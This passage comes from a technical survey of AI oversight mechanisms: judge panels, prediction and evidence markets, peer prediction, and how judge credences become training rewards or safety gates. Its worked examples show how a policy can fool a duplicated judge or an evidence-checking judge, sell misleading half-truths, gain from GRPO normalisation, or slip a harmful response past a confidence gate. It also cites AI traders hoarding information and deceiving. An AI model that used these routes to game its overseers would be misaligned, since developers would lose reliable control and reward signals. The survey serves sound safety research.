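| Centrally trained weights | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

Stakes were better than equal weights on all three sets, but they beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. They helped far more when one model had information that the others lacked. In another test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research, and one randomly chosen copy could read the relevant abstract. Accuracy was 67.2% with equal weights and 87.1% with stakes.

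Combining the models' probabilities worked better for accuracy than for calibration. On MedMCQA, the staked average had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076, compared with 0.026 for Llama 3.1 alone. Averaging log-odds instead, with the same stakes, reduced the error to 0.021. One likely reason is that averaging probabilities pulls the result towards the middle even when several models have good separate reasons to be confident.

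The experiment doesn't test whether judges report honestly, because the models' predictions were fixed and only the stakes changed. Stakes also don't correct for duplicate judges. Two copies of the best judge both predict that they will beat the benchmark, so both stake heavily and the average counts their opinion twice. In the market, the second copy would have had no profitable trade.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

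Suppose $N$ judges make errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The panel is therefore as precise as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.7, this is $10/7.3$, or about 1.4. A thousand such judges are still worth only about 1.4, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

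The figure of 0.7 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on Hanson's market. Each question paired a right answer with a wrong one, which often reflected a common misconception. A single copy was right 70.2% of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time and did not improve as they grew. The thousand-agent figure is extrapolated from these tests, which is safe if the correlation stays the same.

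More varied panels were somewhat better. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. More random sampling also lowered the correlation, but enough randomness to make a large difference reduced accuracy.

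Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, which pushes a model towards the kinds of answers that raters preferred. In Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this stage, preference training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Preference training is also standard for the general-purpose models that developers use as judges.

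These correlations may be higher than for other tasks, because the questions target misconceptions that many models learned from the same texts. The trading rule was also crude. Each copy bet whenever its confidence, usually between 0.9 and 1, was above the current price, without accounting for the other copies' opinions already reflected in that price. A market of more careful traders might have done at least as well as a single model, but it couldn't have found information that none of them had.

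Ignoring the correlation between judges makes a panel badly overconfident. If ten judges each give a claim a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and a developer treats them as independent, the combined odds are about a million to one. If the ten carry only as much information as 1.4 independent judges, a rough correction gives odds of $4^{1.4}$, or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.87.

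### A policy that needs to fool only one kind of judge

Say a panel has three copies of judge A and one copy each of judges B and C. All five give a certain wrong answer a probability of 0.05. A policy in training then discovers a phrase that makes A raise its probability to 0.99 and doesn't affect B or C. The majority vote now passes the answer by three to two, and the mean probability rises to 0.61. The policy had to fool only one judge because three of the panel's five members are copies of it.

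Developers could build such a panel by accident. Li notes that the 174 reward models in RewardBench 2 were trained with a few closely related methods, so the five most accurate could easily be near-copies of each other.

Counting each kind of judge once lowers the mean to 0.36, which blocks the answer at a threshold of 0.5. But when the mean serves as a reward, 0.36 is still much higher than 0.05, so training reinforces the phrase. Using the lowest probability on the panel would remove that incentive, since the policy would gain nothing until it had fooled every kind of judge. But a single judge that gives needlessly low probabilities could then hold back good work.

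A low correlation on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee protection during training either. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand has some feature that fools A, B and C. It would barely change the measured correlation between their errors, but training could drift towards answers with that feature, as in section 1's example of a single judge. Developers would therefore need to measure the correlation again on the outputs of a policy trained against the panel, especially since safety judges share some blind spots, as the section on training against a judge's probability describes.

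## Markets that settle on a judge's final belief

The market in section 7 pays its traders when somebody learns whether the claim was true. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) notes that the correctness of such a market depends on this step. An election has an official result, but nobody may ever learn whether a proof too long to check is correct, and developers need oversight most for work of that kind. Several researchers have therefore proposed markets that settle on something other than the truth.

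### Predicting where the judge will end up

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a market that settles on what a judge believes after hearing the arguments. In the original proposal, the judge is a person. Training involves two language models, called here the predictor and the arguer.

1. The predictor reads a yes/no question and forecasts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
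2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that forecast.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecasts stop changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training scores each of the predictor's forecasts against the judge's final probability and rewards the arguer at each step for the change in the forecast. Developers then discard the arguer and give new questions to the predictor alone.

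Suppose a proof seems to have a gap, but a known lemma closes it. A judge would give the proof a 0.8 probability of being correct after reading it, 0.2 after hearing about the gap, and 0.9 after seeing the lemma. A predictor that follows the judge's current opinion forecasts 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The arguer earns 0.6 for pointing out the gap and 0.7 for producing the lemma, and the predictor's first two forecasts score badly against the final 0.9. A predictor that forecasts 0.9 from the start gets a perfect score and leaves the arguer nothing to earn. The predictor therefore scores best by anticipating every argument.

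Hubinger got the idea from the case of a trader who can influence the event that a market is about. If "yes" shares cost $0.40 and the trader can raise the probability to 0.6, each dollar buys shares worth $1.50. If the price remains stable despite such traders, it must already reflect anything they could do. Here the event is the judge's final belief, and traders influence it with arguments.

Both models must be myopic, meaning they consider only their reward for the current step. An arguer that planned ahead could release a misleading fact first and the decisive one later, and be rewarded for both movements. Hubinger also wants each argument to come with a saved copy of the arguer that wrote it. A later arguer could question that copy or inspect its internal workings, and would earn a large reward for exposing a lie.

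### A persuaded judge may still be wrong

At best, the predictor gives calibrated forecasts of the judge's opinion. If a false argument convinces the judge more than any rebuttal does, the forecasts settle on the false answer. Hubinger accepts this, but tentatively thinks the result is probably better than in ordinary debate, because arguments for every position count rather than for only two. Ofer, a commenter on the post, described a worse case in which the first argument persuades the judge and also stops the judge from reading any others, which would make the forecasts perfectly stable.

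Other replies questioned whether the procedure could handle hard questions even with a sensible judge. One commenter gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers when the judge can check only the sum of two numbers at a time. In debate, the two sides can keep halving the list until they reach a sum that the judge can check, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 numbers. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the arguer's total for half of the list, so the arguer has to go through all 1,000 numbers.

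Hubinger replied that arguments could include the predictor's own answers for shorter lists. If those answers are right, the judge only has to add two of them together, and by induction the answers for longer lists are right too. The commenter answered that wrong answers could also support each other. The predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify the claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Most questions lack the obvious order from simple to complex that rules out such circles in arithmetic. Some other argument may usually break the circle, and both Hubinger and the commenter wanted to see experiments.

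The same commenter doubted that training would converge. Suppose the judge must estimate how many of a very large number of coins came up heads, and does so by counting the heads it has seen and adding half the number of unseen coins. An arguer that reveals one random coin at a time changes the estimate by 0.5 at every step, and earns about that much each time. It would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true total immediately, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hubinger said that a properly myopic arguer wouldn't reason this way, because it would take the predictor's forecast as given and ignore how its own habits had shaped that forecast. But he conceded that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this kind of myopia.

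Some questions also take longer to think through than any question in training. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. After a fixed number of rounds, the final belief might depend mostly on that person's background and temperament. Hubinger would stop only when the forecasts converge, but he couldn't say what a predictor would do with a question that needs more rounds than any it had seen.

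### Market making with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on 16 models. A model answers a question, explains its answer and gives a probability. A second copy of the model then argues for changing that probability as much as possible, and the first copy answers again. The exchange ends after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

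| Test set | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but its own figures for the five models average −0.3.)

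The gains came mostly from the Qwen models. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 results for the nine GPT and Llama models. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by 1 point on average. Among the Qwen models, those with 4 to 14 billion parameters tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't follow the arguments well and that larger ones have less room to improve.

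The experiment provides little evidence about Hubinger's proposal. Gho and colleagues only prompted the models, so no model learned from the rewards that are supposed to teach models to anticipate arguments in their forecasts. There was also no separate judge, and the probability was the answering model's own belief. The comparison with the first answer can't separate the effect of the opposing arguments from the effect of having more attempts. A control in which the model reconsiders its answer without any arguments would help. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and didn't test deceptive traders, which are the main worry for oversight.

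### Paying for half of the truth

Even a judge that reasons perfectly can reward misleading evidence. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example with a buyer who needs a probability for some event and starts at 0.1. A seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the buyer's probability to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. For instance, the event might be that a program leaks passwords, the first fact that one function stores them unencrypted, and the second that the program rarely calls this function.

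The seller's pay is the improvement in the buyer's log score. If the event happens, the pay is $\ln(0.4/0.1)=1.39$ for the first fact alone and $\ln(0.2/0.1)=0.69$ for both. The table also shows the case where the event doesn't happen, and the averages.

| Seller reveals | Buyer's probability | Gain if it happens | Gain if it doesn't | Average, by the buyer's belief | Average, given both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
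| First fact only | 0.4 | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Both facts | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the buyer pays what the information seems to be worth after reading it, the half-truth earns about seven times as much as the whole truth. Yet the last column shows that the half-truth leaves the buyer slightly worse off than no information. The right estimate is 0.2, and the buyer's original 0.1 is better than the 0.4 that the half-truth produces. The problem is that the payment depends on a belief the seller has just shaped. If it depended on whether the program really leaked passwords, the seller would expect to lose money on the half-truth.

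AI models seem to hold information back in markets. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI traders could publish messages as well as trade. They were judged to be hoarding information when their public messages were much shorter than their private reasoning and different in content, which happened in 99% of the markets on average. A short message could be a summary, so this measure probably overstates the problem. However, telling the agents about the results of earlier experiments widened the gap between messages and reasoning and increased outright deception.

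Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose one fix for buyers and another for training. In an earlier design, the buyer sends an AI agent to read sellers' information and decide what to purchase. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let this agent buy further information about the offers, such as a fact-check, and let the agent that assesses the fact-check do the same, up to a fixed depth. The buyer must also receive everything the agents buy. Suppose a buyer is choosing between raw beans and rice and learns that raw beans are toxic. Another seller, responding to this warning, adds that boiling removes the toxin. If the agent uses this only to assess the warning and doesn't pass it on, the buyer eats rice and never considers the better option of boiled beans. They prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer can't expect to do better under any other protocol in which each decision uses only information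 the buyer has paid for.

During training, copies of the same model add information in turn until adding more would not raise any copy's expected score. The judge then scores every contribution using everything it has learned. If the first copy reveals only the first fact, a second copy can add the other. Scored against the final probability of 0.2, moving the judge from 0.1 to 0.4 earns −0.05 and moving it from 0.4 to 0.2 earns 0.09. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts, so it has no incentive to leave one out. This method extends Hubinger's market making from yes/no forecasts to any decision.

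They concede that the repair is incomplete. Suppose a judge is about to choose the wrong one of two options, and a cheap fact would change its mind. An equally cheap but misleading reply would change it back, and rebutting that reply would cost 100 times what the decision is worth. The first copy then stays silent, because it would lose the exchange. They hope to prove that the resulting loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but haven't done so. Their analysis also assumes that the judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever it has read, so it doesn't cover judges that bad arguments can persuade.

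### Settling on a later trader's report

Another approach is to reward judges for agreeing with each other, but the simplest version rewards lying. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe two traders who start from a probability of 0.5. The first receives evidence that puts its credence at either 0.49 or 0.99. The second has almost no evidence of its own and mostly adopts the first one's report. The first trader's loss is its expected log loss, calculated using the second trader's probability. If its credence is 0.49 and it reports that, it loses 0.69. If it reports 0.99 instead, the second trader believes it, and it loses only about 0.06, because the expected loss is lower when both reports are confident and agree than when both are uncertain.

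Their solution is to compare each trader with somebody who knows much more. Traders report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. A trader who moved the price from $q'$ to $q$ then receives

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'},$$

where $r$ is the last report. This is the payment from section 7's market, averaged as if $r$ were the true probability. A trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.33 if the last report is 0.9, and loses 0.50 if it is 0.3. The last $k$ traders get a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for a fair comparison.

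The scheme works only if the later traders bring enough independent evidence to outweigh a false report. Independent here means that, once the truth of the claim is fixed, one trader's evidence does not help to predict another's. Under this condition, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a trader's own credence and the final report it expects shrinks exponentially with the number of traders in between. If each trader's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, their bound on this gap falls below 0.01 after 45 traders, compared with 11 traders if the evidence is right 90% of the time.

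AI judges would struggle to meet this condition. In section 7, any number of copies of one model were worth at most about 1.4 independent judges. If all the judges overlook the same gap in a proof, the last report will be wrong, and an honest trader who noticed the gap early will lose money.

The proof also requires a common prior, so all traders must start from the same probabilities and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered self-resolving markets for their own system and concluded that traders wouldn't report truthfully without a common prior. The two conditions are hard to meet together in practice, because models similar enough to share a prior probably also share mistakes. A developer with a few trusted judges could put them last, so that the other traders earn money by predicting what those judges will conclude.

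Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, meaning no trader gains by departing from it alone, but it isn't the only one. If everyone expects the last report to be 0.5 regardless of the evidence, each trader's best report is also 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues can't rule out this equilibrium, but the formula pays nothing when the price never moves, so honest traders earn more. Settling on the last report matters because if the market instead compared each trader with the one two places later, traders could alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited amounts. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments and note that earlier schemes that paid people by comparing them with their peers had mixed results in tests.

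Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a related scheme on language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model was to give its answer, before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer was read is scored by the increase in the natural log of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, it scores 0.69. The score can be positive even when the two answers disagree, because a correct answer to a tricky question can help the expert predict another model's mistake.

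The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. Training it on the peer prediction reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The reward also worked better than the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, whereas peer prediction still worked across size gaps of more than 100 times.

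These results are encouraging for weak overseers, but the reward still measures how well answers predict each other. If most of the models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it helps predict the others. The proof that answering honestly is the best strategy again assumes a common prior. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can approximately replace that assumption if the experts and the answering models come from the same population.

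### Settling on the evidence

Evidence markets settle on material that anyone can inspect, rather than on a comparison between beliefs. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market on which AI model is better at some task. Traders bet on the answer and can submit test questions with known answers. The market closes after a set number of questions have been accepted, and each model's score is the share it got right. A lottery then picks the winner, giving model $i$, with score $\theta_i$, a chance proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the lottery favours the higher score.

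The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding inconvenient evidence. If a trader holds a share $w$ of the evidence the market will collect, withholding some of it changes the models' chances of winning by at most $w/\tau$ in total. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right, model B gets 50, and one trader supplied ten of the questions. With $\tau=1$, the bound is 0.1, or 0.05 for each model, but A wins the lottery only 55% of the time. With $\tau=0.1$, A wins 88% of the time, but the bound rises to 0.5 for each model and gives little protection. Hossain and colleagues answer that whoever set up the market can ignore the lottery and use the scores directly, but the prices would then forecast a lottery whose result is not used.

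Traders also earn money for submitting evidence. The size of the stakes depends on $b$, which is constant in section 7's market but here shrinks as good evidence accumulates. A trader who submits evidence and leaves the price unchanged receives the reduction in $b$ times $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the price of the outcome that wins, so the payment is never negative. If $b$ falls from 100 to 90 coins, the trader expects 6.9 coins when the price is 0.5 but only 2.0 when it is 0.95. The expected payment is highest when the market is least certain of the outcome.

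Hossain and colleagues have an AI judge decide which evidence to accept. They reject paying people for agreeing with their peers, because the peers may have bets on the result. Anyone who disagrees with the judge can stake money and write a counterargument, but loses the stake if the judge doesn't change its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure. A trader who gets fabricated questions past it can move the settlement in favor of their own bet and also collect the payment for evidence.

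Checking one test question is much easier than deciding which model is better, so the design works well for questions answered by adding up many such checks. It works poorly for proofs, because one wrong step makes a proof wrong even if the other 99 are correct.

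## Turning a probability into a reward or a decision

Developers have to choose how to turn a credence, such as 0.8, into a reward for an answer or a decision about whether to run a command. They can compare the number with a fixed threshold, draw a yes or no at random with that probability, or use the number itself. They can also act on the judge's output only when the judge is confident and send everything else to a stronger judge or a person, which Lee and colleagues call a gate.

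The table shows the reward a wrong answer would get under each method, depending on how convincing the judge finds it. The threshold is 0.5, the gate requires 93% confidence in either direction, and the stronger judge always spots the error.

| Use of the credence | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled verdict | 1 in 5% of draws | 1 in 49% | 1 in 51% | 1 in 95% |
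| The probability itself | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Gate | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

### A sampled verdict is a noisy probability

If an overseer samples a yes/no verdict according to its credence, with yes scored as 1 and no as 0, the average reward equals the credence. Basic reinforcement learning updates the policy in proportion to the reward, so on average the sampled verdict has the same effect as using the credence itself as the reward.

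Using a sampled verdict as the reward adds noise that using the probability itself avoids. A verdict drawn with probability $c$ has a variance of $c(1-c)$, which is largest when the judge is most unsure. Training would need about 200 draws per answer to tell an answer at 0.6 from one at 0.5 with reasonable confidence, whereas comparing the two probabilities directly requires no repeated draws.

This matters when comparing binary judges with graded ones, because some binary judges in effect sample their verdicts. If a judge reasons at some length, with randomness in its wording, and then answers yes or no, its verdict is close to a draw from the overall probability described in section 3. A judge that always prints its more likely answer without reasoning first applies a fixed threshold of one half. A fixed threshold creates different incentives from the credence, whether the credence is used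 directly or sampled.

### Two ways to reward the wrong thing

If a policy makes a wrong answer more convincing, so that the overseer's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it gains the full reward under a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.02 if the reward is the probability itself. The threshold also does not reward any further improvement, because 0.51 earns as much as 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would fix that, but a weak policy might then never earn any reward to learn from.

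A graded reward has the opposite problem. It rises with every gain in plausibility, so the policy can increase its reward by making an obviously wrong answer less obviously wrong, even if the answer stays far from any threshold.

The argument for rewarding even low-credence answers is that a calibrated judge's credence is an unbiased estimate of correctness. Answers given 0.09 are right more often than answers given 0.02, so training the policy towards them makes it more accurate on average. But average calibration isn't quite enough. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to every answer, and 40% of the confidently worded answers and 80% of the tersely worded ones are right. If there are equal numbers of each, the judge is perfectly calibrated. Rewarding correctness would teach the policy to be terse, but rewarding this judge's credence would teach it nothing, because every answer would get the same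 reward. If the judge gave confidently worded answers even slightly more than 0.6, training would push the policy towards the style that is wrong more often.

A judge's credence can also reflect how close an answer is to being right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a solution to a school math problem in which every step is correct except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, gave the solution a credence of 0.82. That is far too high for a wrong answer, but a policy that writes such solutions is closer to solving the problem than one that writes nonsense. When a problem is too hard for the policy to solve, rewarding near misses may be the only way to make progress.

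### Eight wrong answers

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, the push towards or away from it is proportional to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation.

Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge gives them probabilities of being correct that range from 0.02 to 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, all eight earn the same reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. Using the probabilities as rewards instead gives an average of 0.055 and a standard deviation of about 0.023.

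| Credence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push under a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push under the probability | −1.53 | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.53 |

Although the judge is at least 91% sure that each of these answers is wrong, the policy still gets a strong push towards the most convincing one. By comparison, a group with four right answers at 0.9 and four wrong ones at 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.4, so each right answer gets a push of only 1.

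Dividing by the spread causes this. Without the division, the best of the eight wrong answers would get 0.035 and each right answer in the mixed group would get 0.4, which is a sensible ratio. The division multiplies the first figure by about 44 and the second by 2.5, so a small difference in score among wrong answers counts for as much as a large difference between right and wrong ones.

The division also breaks the equivalence between the probability and a sampled verdict. If the judge sampled its verdicts on these eight answers, it would reject all of them 63% of the time, and the group would provide no training signal. In most of the remaining cases, a single answer would be accepted by chance and get a large push. On average, the answer at 0.09 would get a push of about 0.10, a fifteenth of what it gets when the reward is the probability itself. So with GRPO, the noise in a sampled verdict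 offers some protection against learning from tiny differences, but it also wastes much of the useful signal.

Normalizing rewards within a group also exaggerates small differences when the reward comes from a threshold. If seven answers have a credence of 0.49 and one has 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 gives the last one a normalized reward of 2.65. The raw probability would give it the same normalized reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. In a group like this, the raw probability loses its usual benefit near the threshold, which is that a 0.02 increase in credence raises the reward by only 0.02.

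Lee and colleagues measured how often all the responses in a group received identical rewards, which leaves no training signal, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests with eight responses per prompt. For harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups when they cut the judge's probability at 0.5, and in 70–75% when they used the probability itself. Among the groups that did provide a signal early in training, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 with the cut and 0.06 without it. They describe the binary signal as sparse and oversized. It is sparse, but their training also divided by the spread of rewards within each group, which should remove most of the difference in size. The remaining difference is that the probability reward provides a signal in many groups where all eight responses fall on the same side of 0.5. That signal is useful only if the judge's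 small distinctions reflect real differences between the responses.

A developer could leave out the division, ignore groups with a very small spread, or use the probability as the reward only when it exceeds one half. Rounding the credence to three or five levels would be another compromise. Lee and colleagues tested only the two extremes. The next section covers what happened to the policies in their experiments and in Wang's.

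### What economists have proved about tests that people can cheat on

Economists have studied a similar problem with human test-takers. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) consider an agent who always wants approval and can secretly fake the quality that a test measures. Larger fakes cost the agent more. One of their examples is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions only during testing. The regulator publishes the test in advance and wants to approve only cars that meet the standard.

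When faking is hidden, a test with two results, approve and reject, can provably do as well as one with any number of grades, because replacing each grade with the decision it leads to leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. The best test has a passing bar above the real standard and relies on some good candidates faking to reach it.

For example, suppose quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, the real standard is 0, and approval is worth 1 to the agent. Faking an improvement of $d$ carries a penalty of $\gamma d/(1+d)$. If $\gamma=2$, the bar for approval should be 1. Faking an improvement from 0 to 1 then carries a penalty of $2\times\frac12=1$, which is all that approval is worth, so faking isn't worthwhile for any candidate below 0. The penalty is smaller for good candidates between 0 and 1, so the agent does fake their improvements. The test therefore approves exactly the candidates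 that meet the real standard.

If faking is easier, with $\gamma=1.3$, even a bar at the maximum of 2 doesn't deter it, because a candidate just below 0 would give up 0.87 for a certain approval. The best test therefore gives such candidates about a 13% chance of approval without faking, so that they gain nothing by faking. That chance falls to zero for candidates at −1.33 and below. The best two-result test is thus sometimes a sampled verdict, with a probability of approval that rises with quality. At $\gamma=1$, the best test also has to reject a fifth of the good candidates. If candidates give up nothing by faking, no test provides any information.

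The result supports coarse grades but not sharp thresholds. Its lesson for AI judges is probably that raising a threshold helps if wrong answers that clear it are harder to find in training than right ones, but does little if persuasive wrong answers are easy to produce.

Finer grades become valuable once the person reading the results can see how many items are fake, even without knowing which ones. Perez-Richet and Skreta show this with a three-grade test. Suppose that 30 of 100 proofs are correct, that the reader gains 1 by accepting a correct proof and loses 1 by accepting a wrong one, and that faking takes no effort. With two grades, the agent passes off 30 of the wrong proofs as correct. Half of the approved proofs are then wrong, so the reader gains nothing from the test.

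Suppose the test now gives 20 of the correct proofs a top grade and the other 10 a middle grade. Of the wrong proofs, 10 get the middle grade and 60 fail. The middle pile is half right, so the reader is just willing to accept it, and the agent gets 40 acceptances. If the agent fakes even one proof, the middle pile becomes more than half wrong and the reader rejects all 20 proofs in it. Faking can win back at most 20 acceptances through extra top grades, so the agent gains nothing. The reader gets a value of 20 out of a possible 30. With an unlimited number of grades, the best test in this two-quality setting secures at least half of the full value, even when faking takes no effort.

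This is a reason to prefer probabilities, but only if someone keeps checking what the numbers currently mean. A developer who regularly labels fresh outputs from the policy can notice that a reported probability of 0.8 now corresponds to an actual frequency of 0.5, and adjust for it. With only yes/no verdicts, the developer couldn't tell the borderline yeses from the rest.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision should respond to a score that people can inflate. In their model, each person's score is their true quality plus an amount of gaming, which grows with the slope $\beta$ of the response and with that person's skill at gaming. Information is lost because people differ in this skill, so a high score may indicate either quality or skill at gaming. If everyone gamed equally, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation.

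In their main example, with quality and gaming skill equally variable and unrelated, the average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4.$$

A designer who ignores gaming would use a slope of 1 and get an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. A designer who keeps refitting the rule to the latest data ends up at a slope of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. The best slope is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. At that point the data would justify a slope of 0.74, but using it would bring back the gaming, so the designer has to commit to the lower slope.

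The analysis covers only linear rules, so it doesn't compare grades with thresholds. It suggests giving the judge's number less weight than its accuracy would justify. In GRPO, however, multiplying every reward by 0.59 has no effect, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels it. A developer who wants the reward to depend less on the judge's number has to drop the division or combine the number with a reward that is harder to game, such as whether the code runs. Frankel and Kartik likewise expect that measures that are easier to manipulate should get less weight.

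Commitment also matters when testing is repeated. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer tests a candidate repeatedly, and a bad candidate can spend resources to imitate a good one. Deterring imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can't commit to future tests mostly uses tests that can produce only passes or only failures, while one who can commit keeps the same test throughout, even when nearly certain about the candidate.

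All of these models assume an agent who knows the rule and weighs drawbacks against benefits. A policy in training may not do either, so it may miss an exploit that a strategic agent would find immediately, or find one by chance that nobody anticipated.

### When to accept, reject or ask

For a decision about a single case, the losses from each kind of error determine the threshold, as section 2 showed. If the overseer can also ask someone to review the case, there are two thresholds. Let $c$ be the credence that a command is safe. Suppose that running a harmful command has a loss of 99, blocking a safe one has a loss of 1, and a review has a loss of 0.2 and always gives the right answer. Running the command without review is best when $99(1-c)\le0.2$, which means $c$ is at least about 0.998. Blocking it is best when $c$ is at most 0.2. Commands with credences between these thresholds should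 go to review.

This range is very lopsided. A gate that requires the same confidence in both directions, such as 93%, would run a command with a 7% chance of being harmful. It would accept an expected loss of 6.9 to avoid the 0.2 loss from a review. If reviewers miss half of the harmful commands, a review is worth less and the upper threshold falls slightly, to 0.996.

Lee and colleagues used a symmetric gate, which requires the same confidence to pass a response as to flag it. They set the level at 93%, the lowest at which the verdicts of Jev, the commercial judge from section 5, were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. On a larger test set, this sent 19% of responses to a stronger judge. Jev still confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11%), errors they call confident misses, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the level to 99% reduced confident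 misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed the stronger judge. Since all the confident errors were harmful responses that passed, it would have made more sense to raise only the level required to pass a response.

A gate can't catch confident misses, because it never sends them to the stronger judge. Sending them may not help much either. In a sample of responses from the end of training, human annotators labelled 10 of Jev's confident passes as harmful. GPT-4o mini, which served as the stronger judge, caught none of the 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. However, these cases were unclear, and the annotators did not both choose "harmful" for any of them. Among the responses that did go to GPT-4o mini, it caught 7 of 9 harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

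When a gate determines the reward, a model can gain almost the full reward by making a harmful response look slightly safer, just as it can with a fixed threshold. A harmful response with an estimated 0.10 probability of harm goes to the stronger judge, which may give it a reward of 0. If the estimate is 0.06, the same response avoids that check and receives 0.94.

### Guaranteed error rates

A judge can also abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) choose the confidence level below which the judge abstains so that the error rate among the remaining verdicts is guaranteed to stay within a limit. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too unsure, it reads three web search results and tries again. If it is still too unsure, it abstains.

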